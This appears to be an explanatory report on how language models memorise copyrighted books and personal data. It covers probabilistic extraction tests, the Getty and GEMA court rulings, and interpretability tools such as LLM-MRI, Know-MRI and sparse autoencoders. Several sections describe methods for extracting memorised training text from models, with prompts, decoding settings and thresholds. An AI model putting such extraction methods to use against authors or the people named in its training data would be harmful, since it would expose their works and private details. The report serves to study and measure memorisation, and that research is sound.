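# Locating memorised copyrighted and sensitive content inside neural networks: scanning methods, visualisation tools and how far to trust them

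## What a network stores and what a scan looks for

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts to fit example data. Some trained networks can reproduce parts of that data. A language model may continue a novel almost word for word from its opening lines, and an image generator may return a particular photograph from its training set. The weights must encode this content in some form, because they are what training leaves behind. Researchers have developed a range of methods, here called scans, that try to show where. A scan takes some content and ranks or maps the parts of the network by their involvement with it.

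Several groups want such a map. Authors, publishers and composers suing AI companies claim that the weights themselves are an unlawful copy of their works. People whose addresses or phone numbers appear in a model's output may ask the developer to delete them, and European data protection law gives them a right to erasure. Developers would like to remove a single book or phone number without changing the rest of the network.

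### How a language model produces text

Most current language models are transformers, which work on tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer turns each input token into a vector (a list of numbers, several thousand long in a large model) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. Each block computes a new vector at each position and adds it to the one already there. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate decoding rule picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the computation runs again.

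*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) illustrates this with the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. Durs". Given this fragment, Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights Meta has published, assigned one token by far the highest probability at each step. Taking the top token every time (greedy decoding) produced the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Greedy decoding gives the same text on every run, at least on the same hardware and settings. Many systems instead draw the next token at random according to the probabilities, so one prompt can lead to different texts.

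The weights stay fixed while the network runs, but the activations, the temporary values it computes, change with each input. A passage that a model can reproduce a year after training must be stored in the weights. Activations are much easier to observe, however, and many of the problems with scans come from using them to locate what the weights store.

An attention block contains many attention heads. At each position, a head computes how much to draw from each earlier position, then copies over a transformed part of the information there. Heads are the only components that move information between positions. When the model has to continue after "Durs", they carry forward the information that "Mr. and Mrs." came before.

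The feed-forward block handles one position at a time. It consists of neurons, each with a set of incoming weights and a set of outgoing weights. Write x for the vector that arrives at the block, kᵢ for the incoming weights of neuron i, and vᵢ for its outgoing weights. The output of the block is then

FF(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, where aᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

The product kᵢ · x is large when x points in the same direction as the neuron's incoming weights, and the function f turns negative values into zero or something close to it. The result, aᵢ, is the neuron's activation, and it sets how much of the vector vᵢ goes into the total. (The formula leaves out constant terms, and Llama models compute aᵢ with one further multiplication. The output is still a weighted sum of the vᵢ.)

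In 2021 Mor Geva, Roei Schuster, Jonathan Berant and Omer Levy pointed out, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, that this sum has the form of a lookup. Each kᵢ works as a key that matches some pattern in the text so far, and each vᵢ as a value that makes certain next tokens more likely. If memorised text worked like that, a search would be easy to design. It would run the model on the opening of a passage, list the neurons with large activations, and find where the passage is stored by checking which of their outgoing vectors most raise the probability of the correct next token.

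The formula doesn't guarantee that storage is concentrated, though, because four thousand small terms can produce the same total as four large ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the model, lists 80 layers with 28,672 neurons each for the 70B version, or about 2.3 million neurons in all. A neuron's contribution also passes through every later layer before it affects the output, and one neuron may respond to many unrelated texts. Experiments can test whether storage is concentrated by switching off parts of a network and checking which text it no longer produces.

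### When a passage counts as memorised

Searching a model for a passage requires a test of whether the model contains it. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives a careful definition for this purpose. A model has memorised a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model, by prompting or any other means, an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. The paper uses "extraction" for cases where a user intentionally gets the model to output training data, and "regurgitation" for any such output, whatever the user intended.

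Two of their examples show what counts as memorisation. Given only the name "Ann Graham Lotz", the image generator Stable Diffusion returned a grainy, slightly shifted version of a photograph of her from its training set, which is memorisation. Another generator, DALL·E 3, produced a recognisable Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. This is not memorisation, because the training data contained no such picture, however much the model has learned about Darth Vader.

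Under this definition, memorisation is a property of the trained model, regardless of who prompts it. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over articles that ChatGPT had reproduced, OpenAI instead called the newspaper's prompts misuse. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the suit by saying that, with the right measurements and code, one could read the day's *Times* off a toothpick. Elaborate enough instructions can produce any text from any object, because the instructions themselves contain the text. Lemley and Cooper make the same point about Microsoft Word, which contains *Hamlet* only in the sense that you can type *Hamlet* into it.

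Comparing how much of a work goes into the prompt with how much comes out can show that a model has stored it. From a short snippet of the first *Harry Potter* book, Llama 3.1 70B generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages, so nearly all of that text came from the model rather than the prompt. When Lemley and Cooper tried the same procedure on *Sandman Slim*, a Richard Kadrey novel that was also in Llama's training data, they got plausible prose that wasn't the book's. That failure is only weak evidence that the model hasn't stored the novel, since newer extraction methods keep finding text that older ones missed.

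Some researchers doubt that even successful extraction reveals what the weights contain. In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2026) argue that copyright evaluation should look at outputs and leave memorisation aside. Lemley and Cooper report that Haviv and colleagues compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where the signals may carry information about the picture but a separate system infers the picture itself. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no separate system, because the model under study generates the text. Their reply seems right for extraction, but it applies less well to scanning tools that use their own decoder to turn activations into text.

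### Store, access route and bystander

People often confuse three questions about memorised content: whether the model contains it, which weights store it, and which components are active when the model produces it. They can also mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

Extraction can establish whether a network stores the content, but not where. Neuron activity is easy to observe but proves little about storage. In an ordinary transformer every layer runs for every token, so reciting *Harry Potter* activates neurons that process quotation marks, surnames and the past tense, along with whatever encodes the book. Many of these neurons would be just as active on a boarding-school story the network had never seen.

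The store is the set of weights that encode the content, and the access route is the set of components that trigger it or carry it towards the output. The two are hard to tell apart because disabling either can stop the model from reproducing the passage. Suppose an attention head carries the name "Dursley" to the position where a group of feed-forward neurons supplies the next words. Switching off the head stops the recital, but the weights that encode the wording are all still in place, and a different prompt might reach those neurons through a different head.

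Lemley and Cooper cite experiments in which further training on some books made it possible to extract other books from the model's earlier training. The further training changed the weights, so the case isn't perfectly clean, but the text of the extracted books can hardly have come from the books used in the further training. More likely, the model had stored it all along and the usual prompts did not extract it.

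A technician can point to the particular ones and zeros that make up an ordinary file. Lemley and Cooper write that even the people who build AI models typically don't know exactly what a model retains or where. Both writers are sure that bits in the model encode memorised works, but they think current methods can't localise the weights responsible. That is a fair description for whole books in large models. A scan usually looks for something smaller, such as one short passage or one name.

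### Two courts, a week apart

Until November 2025, courts had paid little attention to the model itself, as distinct from its training and outputs. That month, courts in London and Munich ruled on it within a week of each other and reached opposite conclusions.

In London, the High Court decided *Getty Images v Stability AI* on 4 November 2025. Getty, the picture agency, had sued the maker of Stable Diffusion, but withdrew a key part of its case during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt 2025, *Press Gazette*). That left a claim of secondary infringement, which depended on whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. According to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims*, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as the weights,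 can be an "article" under the statute. But she held that the model was not an infringing copy, because it neither was nor contained a reproduction. In a passage reprinted in Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025), she wrote that the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" and are purely the product of learned patterns.

This finding may be sound for Getty's pictures, given the evidence Getty brought, but as a general description of Stable Diffusion it does not fit well with the Lotz photograph.

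In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". According to Tobitt, she thought the question had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software generally. Getty argues that the phrase doesn't require anyone to have made an actual copy. If Getty wins, the effect may be limited because, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes, only the downloadable version of the model enters the UK, while the web version runs on servers abroad. In a summer 2026 article, Lemley and Cooper still cite the High Court ruling as the English position and cite no appeal decision.

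In Munich, GEMA, the German collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics in training, but OpenAI argued that GPT-4 and GPT-4o hold statistical patterns and no specific texts. On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court largely sided with GEMA. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, the judges found that simple prompts asking for a song's lyrics returned large parts of them almost unchanged, on a scale that ruled out coincidence. They held that numerical probability values can fix a work just as other media can. CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* stresses that the court ruled against both storing the lyrics in the parameters and reproducing them in the output.

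In an objection that bears directly on scans, OpenAI also argued that GEMA must identify the specific parts of the text inside the model. The court rejected this, finding it enough that the model could generate sequences that recognisably reproduce the lyrics.

The ruling is not final. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had appealed, complaining that the court had misunderstood how the models work. The law firm Hogan Lovells' case tracker entry, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. On 31 July 2026 GEMA won another case at first instance, against the music generator Suno, in the same Regional Court. According to The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*, the order forbids outputs that closely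 imitate six well-known songs.

### What a location is worth in law

American courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of the works it has memorised. Lemley and Cooper expect them to take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work if and only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. By this test, Llama 3.1 70B contains the first *Harry Potter* book but, on present evidence, not *Sandman Slim*. Lemley discloses that he has represented AI companies in some of the cases he and Cooper discuss, and that he had no clients as of July 2026.

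The difficult cases lie between these, such as when a model outputs a work once in a thousand attempts. Nobody would claim that the other 999 outputs were stored in the model, and Lemley and Cooper find it hard to treat the one infringing output differently. They also recognise a weakness in this argument, because the memorised text may have a probability of one in a thousand while each alternative has one in a hundred million. A decoding method that searches for the most probable sequence would then return the memorised text every time. The effort needed to extract a work therefore depends on who is extracting it and with what tools, so the legal answer would change as extraction methods improve.

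The test also departs from Cooper's earlier essay, in which Cooper and Grimmelmann argued that a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it under copyright law. Lemley and Cooper accept that a model may memorise a work in the technical sense without containing a legal copy.

Under either the Munich reasoning or the Lemley and Cooper test, locating a work within a model does little to prove infringement, because the claimant can show the prompt, the output and the original without examining the weights. A scan that found nothing also wouldn't protect a defendant whose chatbot recites the lyrics. Location might matter more in a dispute like Getty's, where the judge asked whether the weights store anything. Proof that particular weights encode a particular photograph would be hard to reconcile with a finding that they hold only patterns.

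The difference between finding stored text and finding only a route to it could matter most for remedies. The *New York Times* has asked for the destruction of models that incorporate its articles. Removing the articles from a model would be far less drastic, but Lemley and Cooper call complete removal very difficult and perhaps impossible, with unpredictable damage to the rest of the model. Reliably locating the stored text would help. Disabling an access route only stops certain prompts from working and leaves the encoded text in place. Under the Munich ruling, which treats storage as an infringement in its own right, that would not end the infringement, although a claimant would still need some output to prove that the text remained. If the test is ease of extraction, blocking the route could be enough, as long as nobody finds another easy way to extract the text.

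## Establishing that the content is memorised

A scan ranks components for any text, including text the model has never seen. Before interpreting the ranking, a researcher therefore needs evidence that the model has memorised the passage and isn't just good at guessing how such passages continue. The usual evidence is an extraction test, which takes little compute on a model with open weights. The test also shows the wording the model produces, which can differ from the printed text.

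### The extraction test

An extraction test uses 100 consecutive tokens from the passage, with the first 50 as the prefix and the other 50 as the suffix. The model is given the prefix and continues it by greedy decoding for 50 tokens. An exact match between the continuation and the suffix counts as extraction.

This simple version misses a good deal of memorised text, because a single wrong token can change everything generated after it. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an openly released research model. The model ranked the correct token first for each of the first 36 tokens of the suffix, but second for the 37th. Greedy decoding therefore picked a different token at that step, and the output never returned to the original text. If it had picked the second-ranked token there,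 it would have reproduced the rest of the suffix exactly.

Hayes and colleagues therefore compute the probability of the whole suffix. Writing x for the prefix and y₁ to y₅₀ for the tokens of the suffix,

P(suffix | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y₅₀ | x, y₁, …, y₄₉)

The researcher feeds the model the prefix and the correct suffix together. One run gives the probability of each correct token given the text before it, without the model having to generate anything. The result depends on the decoding rule. Most studies use top-k with k = 40, which keeps only the 40 most probable tokens at each step, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and draws from them. In the Pythia example, the product of these probabilities was 16.2%, so repeated sampling would produce the exact text about once in six attempts.

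Small differences in per-token probability compound into large ones over 50 tokens. If the average (strictly, the geometric mean) is 0.98, the whole suffix has a probability of 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. If the average is 0.90, that drops to about 0.005, or one in 200. An average of 0.5 would be good guessing for prose the model had never seen, yet it gives the suffix a probability of less than one in a hundred trillion.

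The suffix has to be long enough to rule out coincidence. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the accepted minimum as 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words. It criticises *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. That paper counted every run of five or more words that occurred both in an output and anywhere in the book, and it pooled 100 outputs for each excerpt. Its prompts were detailed summaries of the excerpts and often contained phrases from the book. It discounted five-word overlaps with the prompt but made no comparison with books the models hadn't seen, so the share of coincidental matches is unknown.

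Cooper co-wrote much of the work behind the current standard, so is hardly neutral. Still, the objection seems right, because a phrase like "two cups on the table" could appear in almost any novel. Cooper accepts that the same paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine.

### Two hundred books and fourteen models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applied the probability test to 200 books and 14 models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta used in training its Llama models. The researchers drew 100 books at random and chose the rest by hand, including some very popular books, some obscure ones and some by authors who were suing Meta.

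For each book, the researchers tested a 100-token window, then moved it forward ten characters and tested again until they reached the end. *The Great Gatsby* gave about 27,000 windows. They overlapped the windows heavily because outsiders rarely know where a developer cut the text into training sequences, and a passage may be extractable from one starting point but not from another nearby. They counted a suffix as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token. They then calculated each book's coverage, the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted suffix.

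By this test, most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, but there were extreme exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 sequences, yet it had memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*, and its coverage of the first *Harry Potter* book was about 96%. The next table gives coverage at two stricter thresholds for three models, all trained on data that included Books3.

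| Model | *Harry Potter*, suffixes at 1% or more | *Harry Potter*, at 50% or more | *Sandman Slim*, at 1% or more | *Sandman Slim*, at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Models of about the same size can differ widely on the same book. Coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was about 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, 6% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B. The tests gave the model the book's true text before each 50-token suffix, so high coverage doesn't mean that the whole book can be extracted in one go. The near-complete copy of *Harry Potter* came from a separate experiment, and the researchers call that result unrepresentative.

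Prefix length also affects how much text can be extracted. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. A passage that fails the standard test may well be in the weights, so a scan that treats it as unmemorised may rest on a false premise. However, a section of around 45,000 characters in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* stayed largely unextractable at every prefix length tested, up to 800 tokens.

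### What near-exact copies add

The exact test rejects a suffix that differs from the source by a single comma. *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim*, by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, gives a similar example for Llama 1 13B and a well-known sentence about Tom and Daisy in *The Great Gatsby*. Greedy decoding gives the right words but ends with an ellipsis where the book has a full stop. This version has a probability of 14.8%, the exact text 14.3%, and a third version with two small edits 6.7%. Anyone asking whether the model has memorised the sentence would want to count all three.

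Counting every such variant is impractical. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to substitute up to two tokens in a 50-token suffix. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) instead searches only the most likely continuations. The method keeps only the 20 most probable partial texts at each step, then adds up the probabilities of the final texts that are within five edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. The total is a lower bound because the search may have dropped some valid variants. For the *Gatsby* sentence, it was 71.6%, five times the probability of the exact text.

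They also tested the method on 10,000 Wikipedia sequences from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, whose developers have published its training corpus. Exact greedy matching extracted 0.61% of the sequences and the exact probability test extracted 1.42%. Allowing five edits raised these figures to 1.62% and 2.57%. The rates stayed close to zero on held-out Wikipedia text from after the training cutoff, so the extra matches under the looser criterion weren't just coincidences.

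For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, near-exact matching added 1,606 sequences that the exact test missed. In four out of five of these, the exact text had zero probability. This can happen because the top-k rule excludes any text that needs even one token outside the top 40. Often the near-exact match differed only trivially from the exact text, such as by a space after a dash.

A scan that scores components by how much they raise the probability of the next token in the printed text will give misleading scores wherever the model has learned a different edition or its own punctuation. It would be safer to score components against the text the model produces, and to leave out the few tokens where that text differs from the printed one.

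### Choosing comparison texts

Ideally, a researcher would train the model twice, with and without the passage, and compare the two. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines memorisation as the change in a model's predictions when one example is missing from the training set. Few people can afford to do this for a large model. Researchers who use the extraction test instead assume that the model wouldn't have produced the text without training on it. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) points out that this assumption is reasonable for long and complex strings but may fail for short or simple ones.

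Researchers can check the assumption with comparison texts. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. With ten-token suffixes, greedy decoding reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, but the false-positive rate on the newer passages was 1.84%, so ordinary guessing could account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction. With 50-token suffixes, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

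The same paper turns this comparison into a formal test. Score N comparison texts and the candidate passage in exactly the same way, then compute

p = (1 + number of comparison texts that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

If none of 999 comparison texts scores as high as the candidate, p is 0.001. A text of the same kind that the model had never seen would have at most a one in a thousand chance of a p this low. This holds only if the comparison texts are of the same kind as the candidate and new to the model. A high p doesn't show that the model hasn't memorised the passage, because another prompt might still elicit it.

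A single book has no population to sample from, so Cooper and colleagues paired each of four books with a newer one by the same author. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, their match for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had very likely seen many times, so they removed such quotations. They then used the probability of the most predictable suffix in each newer book as the threshold for the older one. For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, far below the 0.1% used in the 200-book study. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, though only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts per suffix. A threshold set by one book's highest score is weaker evidence than the formal test, but these results are another reason not to treat a passage as unmemorised just because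 it falls below 0.1%.

A scan also needs comparison texts to rule out components that are not specific to the passage. Suppose a model can recite a paragraph from an old sea novel. A researcher records how active each neuron is during the recital and subtracts its activity on a batch of football reports. The neurons with the largest differences turn out to respond to ships, archaic dialogue and the past tense. They would respond the same way to other old sea novels, so the scan has identified neurons associated with the genre rather than with the memorised paragraph.

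The researcher then replaces the football reports with paragraphs of the same novel that the model can't continue. Author, period and vocabulary now match, so the nautical neurons drop out of the ranking. But the model predicts each token of the memorised paragraph with near certainty and most tokens of the others with low confidence. The highest-ranked neurons are now those that become active whenever the next token is easy to predict, as it would be if the model were counting to a hundred.

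To remove these, the researcher needs a comparison text that is easy to predict but new to the model, such as a newly written roll-call that repeats one formula with different invented names. The researcher should measure the token probabilities in both texts and compare only positions where the model is about equally confident. Any component that remains is a better candidate, though it could still be part of the access route, or the model could use it to recite *any* memorised text. Testing a second memorised passage from another book would help to reveal the latter.

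Text published after training is a useful comparison mainly because the model can't have been trained on it, and a new book by the same author also matches the style. But new books can include older text, so the publication date isn't enough. When Cooper and colleagues ran their 200-book procedure on four books from 2025, the only suffixes that registered as extracted were copyright notices and popular quotations. Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not been trained on whole copyrighted books, likewise reproduced Bible verses and a line from a Barack Obama speech that Coates quotes. Excluding such borrowed text, the most probable suffix Cooper and colleagues found in one of the 2025 novels, Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, had a probability of roughly 10⁻¹⁶.

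Some works have no close match for comparison. There can be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, so a researcher has to use other mysteries or general English prose and qualify the claim accordingly. Researchers who train their own models can avoid this problem by training them on random strings. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) used strings of 100 random binary digits. Nothing in such a string helps to predict the next digit, so a model that completes it reliably must have memorised it. In ordinary text, attention patterns may also help to distinguish recall from guessing.

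### People and characters

A fact about a person can be worded in many ways. A model might say that Hermione Granger's parents are dentists, that they run a dental practice, or that her mother and father both look after teeth. An exact-match test would treat these as three different suffixes. It makes more sense to ask about a fact in several ways, accept any correct answer, and add up the probabilities of the acceptable answers to each question.

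A correct answer could be a lucky guess from the name or the context, so suitable comparisons are the same questions about an invented person or a character from a book published after training. Even a clear result doesn't identify the source, because the model could have learned about a character like Hermione from reviews, fan sites or film summaries.

One common test, name cloze, blanks out a character's name in a passage and asks the model to fill it in. Zhang, Seminck and Amsili (2024) conclude that it can't establish whether training violated copyright, and note that a model may recognise a book without having memorised its text. A scan based on name cloze might therefore find the parts of the network that link the plot to the name and miss any memorised text.

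Phone numbers and addresses differ again, because the exact string matters but is far shorter than 50 tokens. Length matters only because it makes a correct guess unlikely, and a few random digits are enough for that. A blind guess at seven digits succeeds about once in ten million tries. A sensible test compares the probability that the model gives the real number after a person's name with the probabilities it gives many other numbers in the same format.

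### When the weights are closed

A researcher who has neither the weights nor an interface that reports token probabilities can still estimate the probability of a suffix by sampling. Hayes and colleagues checked this on 250 passages with Pythia 6.9B, and the results of 1,000 samples per passage matched the computed probabilities. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. A 95% chance of seeing a suffix at least once therefore takes about 300 attempts if q is 1% and about 3,000 if q is 0.1%. Reliably estimating a probability as low as 0.1% takes around 100,000 attempts.

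A negative result from a commercial chatbot is even weaker evidence than one from an open model, because developers tune chatbots to answer rather than to continue a text, and the service may filter their output. Even so, Cooper cites *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that some leading commercial models have memorised enormous amounts of copyrighted material. Nguyen and colleagues note that commercial models can recall much of the first *Harry Potter* book word for word.

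Only someone with access to a closed model's weights or activations can scan it for a passage. Outsiders can scan an open model that reproduces the same text, but they cannot match the neurons they find to neurons in the closed model. This is because separately trained networks start from different random weights, and the numbering of neurons within a layer is arbitrary.

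## Mapping activations with visualisation tools

Once a researcher has an open model and a passage it has demonstrably memorised, the easiest next step is to run the model on the passage and look at the activations. There are too many numbers to read, so visualisation tools condense them into a heatmap, a graph, a ranked list of neurons or a page of example texts. Some of these tools take their names from brain imaging. In the one that takes the comparison furthest, a bright spot does not mark a place in the network, although such names suggest that it does.

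### LLM-MRI step by step

LLM-MRI is a free Python package from two Brazilian universities. *LLM-MRI Python module* (Costa, Figenio and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a "brain scanner" for language models. The user supplies a model and a set of documents, each with a category label. The paper's example uses BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words, and news articles labelled "fake" or "true".

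The package first runs the model on every document and stores the activations. The later steps need one vector per document at each layer, but Costa and colleagues don't explain how the package derives it from the vectors for individual tokens. They describe the activations as those of the feed-forward layers, but their example has 768 numbers per layer. That is the length of the vector passed between layers in the standard version of BERT, whose feed-forward blocks each have 3,072 neurons. The maps therefore probably show the vector after a whole layer, which also includes the output of the attention heads and of all earlier layers.

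Next, the package reduces each layer's vectors from 768 numbers to two, so that every document becomes a point on a plane. The paper uses UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) for this. UMAP finds each point's nearest neighbours in the original space, often 15 of them, and links the point to each one, giving closer neighbours more weight. It then places the points on a plane and moves them in small steps, pulling linked points together and pushing others apart, until neighbours in the original space are mostly neighbours on the plane. The axes have no meaning of their own, and the distance between two far-apart clusters doesn't reliably show how different they are.

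The package then divides the plane into a grid, for example 10 by 10, and colours each cell by how many documents fall into it. The user can display one category at a time. Each layer gets its own plane and grid.

Finally, the package builds a graph in which every cell is a node. An edge joins two cells in neighbouring layers if at least one document activated both, and its weight is the number of such documents. The user can drop low-weight edges to make the graph readable. An edge doesn't represent a connection in the network. Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so documents with similar vectors at one layer tend to have similar vectors at the next, and this alone would produce high-weight edges.

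### What a grid cell stands for

The paper describes the cells in two incompatible ways. In its list of features, regions "aggregate neurons with similar activation patterns", which would make a cell a group of neurons. In the method description, a cell is a region of the reduced space that activation values from the original layer map to.

The second description fits what the package does. Each edge records how many documents activated both of the cells it connects, so each document must have a position in each layer's grid. The documentation on PyPI's *LLM-MRI* page gives stronger evidence, because it describes a built-in test that predicts a document's label from the reduced activations. The test needs a reduced vector for every document. A cell is therefore a region of the space in which the package places documents.

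Suppose the activations of 1,000 documents at one layer form a table with 1,000 rows and 768 columns. UMAP turns each row into a point, using all 768 columns to decide where to place it. If 40 true articles land in the same cell, the network computed similar vectors for them. The cell doesn't correspond to a special group of neurons, so a researcher can't remove it by switching off part of the network.

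In an MRI image, by contrast, each point corresponds to a fixed piece of tissue. A researcher could make a comparable map by transposing the table, so that each point is a neuron described by its activity on the 1,000 documents. Cells would then contain neurons that tend to be active together, though these neurons might still play no part in producing the memorised content.

The current version of the package also offers two older reduction methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and singular value decomposition (SVD), and can keep more than two dimensions. When it keeps more than two, it draws no grid and links neighbouring layers by the correlation between their activations. A PCA dimension is at least a fixed weighted sum of the layer's coordinates, so a researcher can look up which coordinates have the largest weights, although all 768 usually contribute.

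### What researchers have used it for

The fake news demonstration consists of two maps of BERT's second layer, one for fake articles and one for true ones, and a graph of the same layer with edges coloured blue for fake, orange for true and green for shared. Costa and colleagues don't report how well the maps separate the two categories, or compare them with what chance would produce.

In 2025 Gomes-Jr, Santanchè and colleagues named the graphs Neural Region Activation Graphs in *Explicabilidade de LLMs usando Grafos de Ativação de Regiões Neurais (NRAGs)* and described two applications. In the first, they used medical students' marks to divide their written answers into high and low expertise. The graphs for the two groups differed in assortativity (how far nodes link to nodes with a similar number of links) and in whether most of the weight lay in early or late layers. In the second, they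 compared abstracts from different fields of computing. Artificial intelligence shared many cells with computer vision but few with digital libraries.

Neither paper applies the method to books, named people or copyright. Gomes-Jr and colleagues mention further work, but on discourse analysis and how models learn tasks during fine-tuning. They add that first results were significantly worse for decoders than for encoders. Encoders, like BERT, read a whole text at once, while decoders produce text token by token. Llama, Pythia and the other models in the extraction experiments are decoders, so the method seems weakest on the models most relevant to this report.

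### Know-MRI

*Know-MRI* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that puts eleven existing interpretation techniques behind one interface. The user chooses a model and a prompt, sometimes with the correct answer, and the tool offers the techniques that can handle that input. Some rank feed-forward neurons by their contribution to the answer. Others show how much each position attends to earlier ones, and others convert the vectors at intermediate layers into token probabilities to show what the model would predict at that stage. Several of the techniques identify actual components, such as neuron 3216 in layer 29, which LLM-MRI does not do.

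The tool supports nine model families, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen, and 13 datasets. One dataset contains copyright-free books from a translation collection. Liu and colleagues test factual knowledge, arithmetic and emotion recognition, but not word-for-word recall.

When a request typed into the graphical interface doesn't have the expected form, the tool has GPT-4o rewrite it and searches its datasets for a matching item. This helps a beginner who types "I'm curious about MacApp", but whether a model reproduces a memorised passage may depend on the exact wording of the prefix. The code interface is a better choice for investigating memorised passages because it lets the researcher control the prompt.

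In the MacApp example, two ways of ranking neurons also shared only one of their top four. Llama 2 7B was given the prompt "MacApp, a product created by", with "Apple" as the expected answer. The overlap is still far more than chance, since the model has about 350,000 feed-forward neurons and two random sets of four would overlap about once in 22,000 tries. But the shared neuron mainly promotes the token "Mac", which is part of the prompt. One ranking also included neurons that promote "Apple", while the other's top four had none.

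Liu and colleagues interpret the overlap as evidence that the techniques support each other and that the tool works. The overlap does suggest that both techniques respond to the subject of the sentence, but neither ranking shows whether that neuron stores anything about who made MacApp. The paper's user study didn't test this either, because the ten researchers in it rated things like ease of use and the variety of methods.

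### Sparse autoencoders and feature browsers

A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes a ranking of neurons hard to interpret. One explanation is that a network represents each concept as a direction in activation space, and these directions overlap, so the network can represent more concepts than it has coordinates. Researchers try to recover these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network trained on the activations of the first, usually at a single layer.

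Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard design. Write h for an activation vector of the language model. The autoencoder computes a much longer list of numbers z, then uses z to rebuild h:

z = f(Wh + b)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

W, b, c and the vectors dᵢ are learned, and f sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

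‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activity in z, so that most of the zᵢ are zero for any one token. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the few largest values. A feature is a number zᵢ together with its direction dᵢ. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 features for Gemma 2 2B, a Google model whose vectors have 2,304 coordinates.

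A feature is a direction in one layer's activations. It shows that some information is present there, but the weights that produced it may be anywhere in the earlier layers.

Feature browsers present the results one feature at a time. On Neuronpedia, the best known, the page for feature 22974 at layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B starts with an explanation written by GPT-4o mini, "programming code related to user interface (UI) components". Pages also list the text snippets that activated a feature most strongly, with their activation values. One such list contains "Activation", "Activists", "deactivating", the French "activités" and Mazda's "Skyactiv" engines, so that feature evidently responds to the letters "activ" rather than to a concept. Users can also enter their own text and see which features it activates.

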